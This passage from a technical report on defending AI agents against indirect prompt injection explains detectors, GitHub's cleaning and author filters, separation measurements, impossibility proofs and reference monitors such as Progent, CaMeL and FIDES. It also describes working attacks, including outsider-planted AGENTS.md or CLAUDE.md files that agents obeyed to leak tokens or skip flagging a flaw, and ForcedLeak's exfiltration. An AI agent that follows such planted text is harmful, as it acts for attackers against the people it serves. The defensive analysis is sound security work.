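Other detectors use a full language model. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) gives prompts for two of them. In one, known-answer detection, the program asks a model to repeat a given word and ignore the text that follows. If the word is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed instructions in the text instead. This method tests the text's effect on a model, so it needs no description of what an injection looks like.

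The second prompt tells a model to answer as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, with "a strong security mindset". The model must return safe text unchanged and remove suspected instructions from any other text. The prompt defines text as unsafe if it contains instructions, so almost any bug report with steps to reproduce the fault would count as unsafe.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a more selective method. A model receives the content and the tool call that the content would trigger, including the call's arguments, and deletes only the words responsible for the call. For the issue-sorting agent, this could leave most of a bug report intact.

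*AttriGuard* contains a prompt that has a model rewrite commands as neutral, third-person descriptions instead of deleting them. The model keeps all names, numbers and dates, so "Please check the settings file" might become "The text mentions checking the settings file." It deletes only claims that a passage is a message from someone to the assistant. An agent that reads the result still learns what the issue contains but no longer finds an order addressed to it.

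All these removal and rewriting methods protect one model by having another read the hostile text. *AttriGuard* prompts the rewriting model to ignore any instructions aimed at it, which relies on the same ability that the agent may lack. But the rewriting model has a narrower job and doesn't need access to tools, so an attacker who misleads it directly gains less.

GitHub's threat-detection job is also a classifier, but it examines the agent's proposed output instead of its input. It can therefore compare the agent's proposed actions with the workflow's purpose, which an input classifier cannot do.

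Classifiers like Prompt Guard rely on injected text differing in some recognisable way from legitimate text. Removing the injected text also relies on being able to delete it without losing useful content.

### GitHub's cleaning steps

Cleaning uses fixed rules and no model. GitHub Agentic Workflows puts the title and body of an issue, or the text of a comment, through seven steps before the agent starts. The workflow's author can then insert the cleaned text into the prompt, and GitHub tells authors to always use it instead of the raw text.

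Suppose a customer reports a harmless bug. The table covers the report piece by piece and shows the effect of each step, in the order GitHub lists them.

| Step | In the issue | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralise mentions | `@maria The export button does nothing.` | `` `@maria` The export button does nothing. `` |
| Neutralise phrases that trigger bots | `I hoped the update that fixes #118 would help.` | `` I hoped the update that `fixes #118` would help. `` |
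| Convert tags | `The page shows <b>Saving</b> and stops.` | `The page shows (b)Saving(/b) and stops.` |
| Filter links | A link to a screenshot on an unlisted image site | `(redacted)` |
| Normalise special characters | The word "export", typed with a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o" | The word "export" in Latin letters |
| Limit size | The whole report, about 60 words | No change, since the limits are 0.5 MB and 65,000 lines |
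| Remove control characters | A pasted error log with hidden codes that colour the text in a terminal | The same log without the codes |
| No step applies | `Please check the settings file before you reply.` | `Please check the settings file before you reply.` |

Several of these steps guard against what the text could do if the agent repeated it in a comment. The added backticks make GitHub display a name or phrase as code, so if the agent quotes the report, GitHub does not notify Maria or link the comment to issue 118. The tag conversion is closer to a content boundary rule in the strict sense, because developers often use tags to separate the parts of a prompt, and after this step an issue cannot contain a working tag.

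The link filter removes any address that does not use HTTPS or whose domain is not on the workflow's list. In the example, the agent loses a screenshot that might have helped. The company could add the image site to the list, but GitHub uses the same list for the firewall, so the agent could then contact the site too, giving data another way to leave.

The customer's last sentence, an ordinary request, comes through unchanged because it has no markup, links or unusual characters. A plainly worded request for something harmful would come through for the same reason. The steps change the form of a text but not the meaning of its sentences. They are designed for injections that rely on hidden characters, markup, links or length.

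An agent may also fetch other issues through GitHub's Model Context Protocol server, which does its own cleaning. GitHub (2025) turned this on by default in December 2025. The server removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text attached to code blocks. This narrows the gap between what a person sees and what the model reads, so a maintainer who reviews an issue is less likely to approve it for the agent while missing a hidden passage.

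GitHub's specification has different rules for text that the agent writes. Removing script tags and similar active content is optional, depending on the type of field, and implementers are to leave code blocks untouched.

### Filtering by author

GitHub's integrity filter pays no attention to wording. It gives each issue, comment or proposed code change a trust level, based on the author's relationship to the project and on whether a maintainer has endorsed the item. GitHub defines these levels, from most to least trusted:

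| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Code changes that the project has accepted, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Items by owners, members and collaborators, and by trusted bots; code changes proposed from within the repository; everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything else, including items by people with no connection to the project |
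| `blocked` | Items by accounts on a block list |

The workflow's author sets a minimum level. When the agent asks for a list of issues, the gateway in front of the tool server works out the level of each issue, removes those below the minimum and passes the rest to the agent. The gateway logs each removal.

Maintainers can change the level of a single item. An approval label raises a stranger's issue to `approved`, and a refusal label lowers any item to `none`, even one by a trusted author. If an item has both labels, the refusal label takes precedence. A block on the author overrides every label. An optional GitHub feature also lets a maintainer approve an item with a thumbs-up.

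GitHub suggests a minimum of `unapproved` for sorting a community's issues, and its example of automated repository maintenance uses that setting. But a customer who has never taken part in the project falls under `none`, so the agent would need a minimum of `none` to sort that customer's issues. GitHub recommends that level for tasks such as spam detection, and warns against applying the agent's output without a review.

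The lockdown mode of GitHub's tool server is a simpler filter that checks only whether the content's author has permission to push code to the repository. If the agent asks for an issue by someone without that permission, the server returns an error. If it asks for the comments on an issue, the server leaves out those by people without that permission. The mode does not affect private repositories.

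According to an early 2026 version of GitHub's security guidance, lockdown mode turns on automatically when a workflow in a public repository uses a custom access token for the tool server. The issue-sorting agent would trigger this if it read the company's private files through such a token. Lockdown would then hide strangers' issues from the agent, so the company would have to turn it off. GitHub lists issue triage among the cases where doing so is safe, provided the workflow has other suitable controls.

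GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains why the company's research group wanted to filter text by its author. The group describes inspecting wording as "a cat-and-mouse game", in which attackers keep rephrasing their text and maintainers must decide how many false alarms they can tolerate. Attackers cannot get past an author filter by rephrasing, because it does not check wording.

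The same property causes the filter to hide a stranger's careful, harmless bug report and pass an injection that appears under a maintainer's name. GitHub Next gives the example of an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, whose comments would still count as `approved`. A more ordinary case is a maintainer who copies a customer's email into a new issue. The filter would treat the customer's words as the maintainer's. It works only if injected text comes from an untrusted account and trusted people have checked whatever they post, label or merge.

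## Why content boundary rules are hard to make complete

A content boundary rule is complete if text from an untrusted source can never act as an instruction. Databases have such a rule to prevent SQL injection, so they are the natural comparison.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is possible when a database parses a user's input as part of a command. A website that looks up customers by surname can prevent this with a parameterised query, which has a placeholder where the surname will go. The database parses the query first, which fixes what the command will do, and then uses the surname only as a value to compare with stored names. The developer does not have to recognise hostile input, because no input can change the command.

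Narisetty and colleagues find the same pattern in other old vulnerabilities. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program, and engineers responded partly by marking data memory as non-executable. They contained these attacks more by separating data from commands than by improving detection of hostile input.

Parameterised queries work because SQL's grammar lets a parser distinguish a command from a value, which English grammar does not. The same words, "Please check the settings file", are an instruction when the user types them and only information when they appear in a customer's bug report. David C adds that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that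 someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary one, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk with a language model.

He presents his conclusion as a judgement about likely progress. Because there is no grammar, a parser cannot separate instructions from data. A trained model might still learn to do so from labels and context, and researchers have measured how well models do this.

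### Measurements of separation

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) hid harmless questions in text that a model was supposed to process. In one example, the model must judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the passage.

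The researchers ran each test twice, once with the question among the instructions and once with it in the data. The separation score considers only the cases in which the model answered the question as an instruction, and gives the share of those in which it did not answer the question in the data. The utility score is the share of all questions that the model answered when they were instructions. The test set has 9,160 examples.

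| Models and method | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no added measures | 20.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4, best prompt found | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Seven open models, no added measures | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Seven open models, best prompt found | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Seven open models, fine-tuned | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Larger models were not better at this. Without mitigations, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5, perhaps because a more capable model can do the task and also answer the question. Fine-tuning almost closed the gap for the open models but made them less useful. GPT-4 with a good prompt did well on both measures, though it had helped write the test set and still answered hundreds of questions it should not have answered. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions were neither harmful nor disguised, so the scores are not attack success rates for current agents.

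A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and normally a word gets the same vector whether it is in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), a later defence, changes the model itself by rotating the vectors of all data tokens by 90 degrees. This labels every word as instruction or data in a way that an attacker cannot imitate by typing. On models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, scores for separating instructions from data rose by 12 to 44 percentage points. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injection, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The label evidently helps, but the model can still act on text labelled as data.

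Models may also give ordinary role labels less weight than the style of the text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from a model's internal state which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained it on identical web text inside different role tags, so it could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. For passages of the model's own reasoning, the probe gave the reasoning role an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% after the researchers removed all the tags, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags.

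The same measure of role confusion predicted how often injections succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least role confusion to 70% in the group with the most. This is a problem for the instruction hierarchy, which relies on the model ranking text by its label.

### Mathematical limits

These measurements come from particular models and might not hold for a better one. Three papers, however, prove limits that hold for any system that meets their assumptions.

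Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that process trusted and untrusted text in one shared stream. They require that decisions such as whether to call a tool depend on what the untrusted text means, not how it is encoded. For example, an issue typed with look-alike letters should lead to the same tool calls as the plain version.

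Their proof begins with how well anyone could infer a text's source from the model's internal representation of it. Let TV be the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV).

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.9, even the best possible detector would be wrong 5% of the time. The next step in the proof is that the same meaning has endlessly many encodings, while training covers a finite number, so correct behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

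The theorem shows only that a guarantee is missing, not that every model fails. Two small models tested by the researchers refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques. The required property is also not quite the same as resisting injection, since a model that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would satisfy it. The theorem does not apply if the design keeps trusted and untrusted text apart, or if code outside the model authorises the tool calls. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as an early example of such a design, so falling outside the theorem does not make a model immune to injection.

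*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a program that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it cannot combine three properties: giving similar prompts similar rewrites, leaving every safe prompt unchanged, and making every prompt safe. The proof treats prompts as points in a connected space, with a risk score that changes smoothly from point to point. Prompts that score below some threshold are safe. If a series of safe prompts converges on a prompt at the threshold, the program leaves every prompt in the series unchanged. Because it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at the threshold unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe.

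Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. The theorem alone guarantees only that some borderline prompts get through. A larger unsafe region remains if the risk rises steeply enough near the threshold. The theorem doesn't cover many real defences, including a classifier that withholds whole tool responses, because it can treat two nearly identical responses completely differently.

Filters that reject prompts have a different limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, someone could build a model that almost always behaves like a given one but responds to certain disguised harmful prompts, which no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell from ordinary prompts. The theorem concerns harmful prompts in general and a model built for the purpose. It rules out a fast filter that works for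 every possible model, but one may still work well for a particular product.

### The routes by which text enters

Even a rule that worked perfectly on issues would leave gaps if text could reach the model in other ways. The issue-sorting agent could receive a stranger's words by any of these routes:

| Route | How a stranger's words could get in |
|---|---|
| Pages, issues and emails | The stranger writes them directly. |
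| Files | The agent opens proposed code, an attachment or a third-party package. |
| Tool descriptions | An outside developer writes the text that tells the model what a tool does. |
| Error messages | A failed command repeats part of the input that caused the failure. |
| Project configuration | A contributor adds or edits a file of standing instructions for agents. |
| Stored memory | An earlier run read a stranger's text and saved notes on it. |
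| Other agents' output | Another agent read the text and passes on a summary. |

Tool descriptions and error messages are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software. The cleaning steps in GitHub Agentic Workflows apply to the issue or comment that starts a run, so text in a source file needs a separate rule.

Text can also look more trustworthy after it has been stored. An O'Reilly article describes ForcedLeak, a flaw that the security company Noma disclosed in Salesforce's Agentforce in September 2025. An outsider could put instructions in the description field of a web form for sales enquiries. The instructions stayed in the company's customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, so the agent read them in a record from the company's own system.

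### GitInject and the configuration-file route

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested several of these routes on real GitHub workflows. Their software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, submits a contribution or issue containing an injection, and checks the outcome. Code checks for leaked credentials by inspecting the state of the repository. A language model judges whether a code review missed a planted flaw, and the researchers check its verdict.

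The study ran eleven attack scenarios, five times each, on five workflows using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Each agent started without a maintainer's approval. Every provider's agent failed at least one high-severity scenario. The study did not test GitHub's strict mode.

Of 69 possible attack channels, 14 worked on real GitHub repositories. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with simulated tools, wrongly classed 10 of those 14 as safe, and two other simulators missed all 14. Some attacks depended on credentials that GitHub's standard checkout step leaves on the machine, and the simulated machines did not have those credentials.

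The most serious failures involved configuration files. Coding agents look for a file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, where a project's owners keep standing instructions. When an outsider proposes a code change, the checkout step copies the proposed version of the project onto the machine, including any such file the outsider added. The agent's program loads that file as the owners' guidance before the review starts, so the outsider's instructions are trusted by the agent reviewing their work.

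The table shows how many attacks succeeded by each route:

| Model | In the description or issue | In a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
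| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Most of these models had learned to resist instructions in a contribution's description, but that did not protect them when the program presented an attacker's text as if the owners had written it. The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted both kinds of attack, so a model can sometimes compensate for the program's mistake. However, each scenario was run only five times, and no successful attacks in five runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

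A configuration file can cause harm without helping an attacker steal anything. In one attack, Claude missed a security flaw in a proposed change when the contribution included a file that narrowed the scope of the review, though it noticed the flaw in a normal review. Preventing the agent from running commands doesn't stop this attack, because the harm comes from the agent failing to give a warning.

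Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the attacks on Claude's coding agent, this time on GitLab and Hugging Face. The configuration-file versions worked in all five runs on both platforms. Stealing a token through the description also worked every time on Hugging Face, but never on GitHub or GitLab. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives both kinds of text the same rank, but they did not confirm this.

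Blocking attacks that arrive through proposed changes can also prevent legitimate reviews. Without defences, all nine such attacks succeeded, and the agents completed all five legitimate reviews. Deleting every `.md` file from the checkout cut the successful attacks to three and the completed reviews to four. A filter on authors also reduced the completed reviews to four. It stopped all nine attacks, but only because they all came from outsiders. It would not stop a harmful configuration file that the project had already merged.

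### Errors of provenance

The configuration-file attacks work because the agent's program assigns the wrong provenance to a text. Another experiment in *ASIDE* suggests how much such a mistake matters. The researchers took 1,000 examples with a question planted in the data and gave the question the vectors meant for instructions. The model then answered it almost twice as often, although the words were the same.

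Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed under-specified where its labels come from. Most systems trust whatever the user types, including any stranger's text that the user pastes in. A single message can also have several sources, as when an employee forwards a customer's complaint and adds a request at the top. A system that trusts the whole message also trusts the customer's words, but one that distrusts it may ignore the employee's request. A more precise label would need to follow the boundary between the request and the complaint within the text.

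A system also needs a default for data that nobody has labelled. FIDES, a research system that attaches trust labels to data, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, according to Narisetty and colleagues. The agent keeps working, so the developer may never notice the mistake. The opposite default, treating unlabelled data as untrusted, follows the old security principle of refusing whatever nobody has explicitly allowed. A forgotten label then makes a task fail, which people notice, but a hurried developer may respond by marking the whole source as trusted.

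### Influence without suspicious wording

Correct labels are of limited use if the rule then checks for the wrong thing. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what defences respond to by giving them only harmless text and changing one feature at a time. They tested Llama 3 and Mistral models with two kinds of defensive fine-tuning, StruQ and SecAlign, as well as five separate classifiers.

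One test used prompts that each contained two unrelated exam questions. Llama 3 with the StruQ defence refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Without StruQ, it refused 0.5% and 4%. Training examples of attacks usually have the injection near the end, so the model had apparently learned to treat later text as an injection.

Another test used 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The classifier Lakera Guard rejected 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary safe prompts. ProtectAI's classifier rejected 53.9%, compared with 13.8%. These differences exaggerate the effect of the words because the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. When the researchers removed the words from the same prompts, the rejection rate fell by 30 percentage points for ProtectAI and 11 for Lakera Guard. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 was much less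 sensitive, rejecting 11.5% of the prompts with the words and 1.7% without them.

Li and colleagues measured false alarms rather than missed attacks, but a defence that relies on position and vocabulary will probably also miss injections that lack the usual signs. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases for a similar reason.

Some harmful text contains no instructions. For example, a bug report might falsely state that a fault affects only an obsolete version, which might lead an issue-sorting agent to give it a low priority. Nothing in the wording distinguishes this from an honest report, so a filter strict enough to remove it would remove honest reports too. A rule about instructions does not cover false information, and the agent cannot ignore the content when its task is to act on it.

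### When an incomplete rule is good enough

Many security engineers accept that content rules will fail but argue that this need not matter. In the words of the O'Reilly article, "the injection isn't the breach; the action is". In its example, ordinary code limits a purchasing agent's payments to $50,000. If an injection causes the agent to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, the code blocks the payment, however convincing the text was.

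This works when the limits are right and the harm shows up in something code can check, such as an amount or a recipient. In the same example, payments of up to $10,000 to approved vendors need no human review, so a false invoice for $9,000 from an approved vendor could still get through. The article acknowledges that some decisions, such as whether an email is phishing, have no values to check. For those, it recommends making the consequences reversible and having a person review the important cases. Limits can also become outdated. In ForcedLeak, Salesforce's list of trusted domains included an expired one, which the researchers registered for about five dollars and used to receive the data.

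A content rule that rarely fails may also be good enough, but a low failure rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some cases evidently resisted repeated attacks.

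Low failure rates are therefore most useful where attempts take a lot of effort or are easy to notice. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may reveal the attack. Anyone can open issue after issue for the issue-sorting agent with almost no effort, so the company would have to notice the failed attempts before one succeeded. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

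## How rules on actions and data flow work

Because content rules sometimes fail, many designers now assume that a model will occasionally obey planted text, and they use ordinary code to allow or block each action. Progent, a university research system, checks which tool the agent calls and with what arguments. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, also track where the data in a call came from and who may read it.

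### The reference monitor

All three systems are reference monitors, an idea that computer security has used since the 1970s. A reference monitor is code that checks every consequential action against a policy before the action happens. Narisetty and colleagues list its classical requirements, which the issue-sorting agent can illustrate:

- **Every action has to pass through the monitor.** If the agent can also reach the network through a shell command that the monitor doesn't handle, rules on its comment tool achieve little.
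- **The agent must not be able to change the monitor or its rules.** A rule file in a folder that the agent can edit fails this requirement.
- **The monitor has to be small enough for people to verify.** Code that compares values can meet this standard. A language model that judges each call cannot.

A monitor also needs a policy. Narisetty and colleagues trace many recent designs to Biba's integrity model, an older set of rules for protecting data from improper changes. When a program reads data less trustworthy than itself, its trust level drops to match, and a program at a low level may not change anything at a higher one. Only approval through a trusted channel can lift this restriction. An agent that reads a stranger's issue therefore loses its authority to take important actions.

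If Biba's rules allowed no exceptions, they would make the issue-sorting agent useless, because it reads a stranger's issue at the start of every run. Progent, CaMeL and FIDES each offer a different way for an agent to do useful work with untrusted text.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on the tool's arguments. A simplified policy for the issue-sorting agent, working on issue 312, might be:

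```
allow  read_issue    when number == 312
allow  read_file     when path matches "docs/internal/*"
allow  post_comment  when issue == 312
forbid post_comment  when body matches "password"
```

When the agent requests a tool call, Progent applies the forbid rules before the allow rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent receives an error message with the reason and can try something else. A rule can instead stop the run or ask the user to decide.

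An organisation, a developer and a user can each write general rules that apply to every task. These rules are ranked, and a lower-ranked rule cannot permit a tool call that a higher-ranked one forbids. Because nobody can write exact rules in advance for every request, a language model writes the policy for each task. It uses the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the policy before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written.

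The requirements of many tasks become clear only along the way. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy has to expand to permit those actions.

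After each tool call, the language model decides, without seeing the call's result, whether the policy may need an update. If so, it reads the result, which could contain an injection, and drafts a new policy.

A separate program then compares the draft with the current policy. It uses an SMT solver, a tool that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and let P′ be the draft. If

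A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the draft allows nothing new, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink, however badly an injection has misled the model that drafts the policy.

In the to-do example, adding the Slack tool is an expansion. If one of the recent emails contains an injection and the model drafts permission to email a stranger, that is also an expansion. The solver cannot distinguish the legitimate request from the malicious one, and guarantees only that both need approval. Approval can come from a person or from a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

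Progent's rules apply to the values in a call, not to where those values came from. The example policy lets the agent read an internal document and comment on issue 312, so it also permits a comment that quotes the document. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the task's own permissions and attacks on the text of the agent's answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them.

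### CaMeL: a plan that comes before the data

CaMeL builds on Willison's (2023) *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which proposes an assistant with two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Its answers go into variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without reading their contents.

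The pattern protects the choice of tools but not the data passed to them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains this flaw with an example from CaMeL's designers. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address. The quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the wrong person, even though its plan was correct.

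CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which extracts the value.
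3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm a call that breaks the policy.

For the request about Bob, the program might look like this:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
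address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title   = ask_quarantined("the document Bob wants", notes)
doc     = fetch_document(title)
send_email(address, doc)
```

The tag on `notes` records that the text came from a file other people can edit, and `address` inherits that tag. When the interpreter reaches the last line, the policy might require a recipient that the user already trusts. If the address in the notes doesn't belong to a trusted recipient, CaMeL asks the user before sending anything.

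An injection in the notes can change the value of `address`, but it cannot add a line to the program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an `if` statement runs, but the privileged model wrote every branch before the agent read anything.

The privileged model therefore has to plan the whole task without access to the data. It can't plan how to carry out the tasks on a to-do list, because the steps depend on the list, which only the quarantined model may read. Somebody must also write and maintain the policies, a burden the CaMeL paper acknowledges. However, extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer may be enough. The company that runs the privileged model would then never receive the user's private data.

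### The strict mode of CaMeL's interpreter

CaMeL's interpreter also has a strict mode, unrelated to GitHub's setting of the same name. It changes which dependencies between values the interpreter tracks. In the program about Bob, `address` has a data dependency on `notes` because the quarantined model extracted the address from the notes. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), strict mode also tracks control dependencies, in which one value determines whether a line of the program runs.

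Suppose the issue-sorting agent runs this program:

```
if fix_is_scheduled(private_plan):
    reply = "A fix is on its way."
else:
    reply = "We have no date for a fix."
post_comment(312, reply)
```

Neither reply contains text from the private plan, because the privileged model wrote both sentences in advance. But anyone who reads the comment learns whether the plan includes a fix. If the interpreter tracks only data dependencies, `reply` has no private tag and the comment is posted. In strict mode, `reply` inherits the condition's private tag, so a policy can block the comment.

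With more tags, the policy refuses more calls, including harmless ones. For this reason, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed FIDES to restrict only direct flows of data. An observer may still infer something from which tools the agent calls. The researchers argue that preventing this would in practice mean banning any tool that might write public data from running after any tool that might have read private data.

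### FIDES: labels that follow the data

FIDES gives each piece of data a label with two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is either public (L, for low) or private (H, for high). The symbol ⊑ means "no more restrictive than":

T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H.

The join of two labels, written ⊔, takes the more restrictive value in each part. If z comes from x and y, its label ℓ is

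ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

Since T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H, a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input and at least as private as its most private one. For example, combining an untrusted public web page with a trusted private file gives

(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H).

When a language model produces a result, everything in its context counts as an input, because nobody can determine exactly which parts influenced the result.

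The private label can also be a list of permitted readers. The join of two such labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues describe two main policies for tool calls:

- **Trusted action:** The call may go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to make it or the arguments that the policy protects.
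- **Permitted flow:** The call may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, R ⊆ S must hold.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Microsoft, requires a trusted action for consequential tools. A call to a tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the policies, so a user can decide to share a private file with an outsider as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision.

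### An untrusted email and a private file

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to read a customer's email, compare the prices in it with her company's price list, and send a summary to her colleague Ben. Only Ana and Ben may read the price list. The company has nothing to protect in the customer's email, so everyone may read it, but an outsider wrote it. After the model has read both, its context has the label

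(U, everyone) ⊔ (T, {Ana, Ben}) = (U, {Ana, Ben}).

The table shows how the policies apply to three calls that the model might now request:

| Call | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to Ben | Fails | Passes, since Ben may read the price list | Allowed |
| Send the price list to an outside address, because of an instruction planted in the email | Fails | Fails | Blocked |
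| Change a price in the list | Fails | Not enough for this tool | Blocked |

FIDES stops the theft without having to recognise the planted instruction. But it would also block the price change if Ana had asked for it herself, because the model had read an outsider's text before making the call. The labels also don't stop the email from misleading the model about the prices, in which case Ben would receive an incorrect summary.

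FIDES can delay the loss of trust by hiding untrusted data. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the current context, the program stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. Ana's assistant could then forward the email to Ben without reading it. For tasks that require reading the contents, the planning model can send the variable to a quarantined model and receive the answer in another variable.

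Unlike CaMeL, FIDES also lets the planning model open a variable and revise its plan, but this makes the model's own context untrusted. A less drastic option is to limit the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no", or a choice from a short list. The label records this limit. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer as the basis for an action because it carries only one bit of information. For example, an assistant could learn from such an answer that an email contains a meeting request, then pass the details to the calendar in a variable it never opens.

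### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announced that developers could use FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES is an experimental feature there, and developers must switch it on. Microsoft's example is an issue-sorting agent much like this report's running example. The tool that reads issues labels their text as untrusted, and the tool that reads files labels its results as private. The tool that writes files does not run if the context contains anything untrusted.

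Microsoft's explanation of FIDES is inconsistent about when it blocks the comment tool. According to the introduction, FIDES blocks comments while any untrusted text is in the context, which would prevent the agent from answering issues at all. In the code and the detailed walkthrough, it blocks them only when the context contains private data. The code is the better guide because it determines what the software does.

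On this reading, FIDES would block the comment quoting an internal design document, even though GitHub's fixed content checks might have allowed it. FIDES would also block a helpful comment that only drew on the document, because the private label covers the model's whole context. The company gave the agent its private files so that the agent could write such helpful comments. With FIDES, the company would have to approve each one or let the agent answer without the files.

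By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables and sends them to the quarantined model when the agent needs to process them. Microsoft says this keeps the planted text away from the main model but adds the cost of a second model and leaves the agent working from summaries. A bigger weakness is that the framework treats unlabelled data as both trusted and public by default.

### AgentDojo and the designers' own results

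The designers of all three systems tested them on AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, created this benchmark from four simulated work environments, in which the agent's tools read and change stored data. Edoardo Debenedetti was later also the first author of the CaMeL paper. Each test pairs something the user wants with something an attacker wants:

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
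|---|---|---|---|
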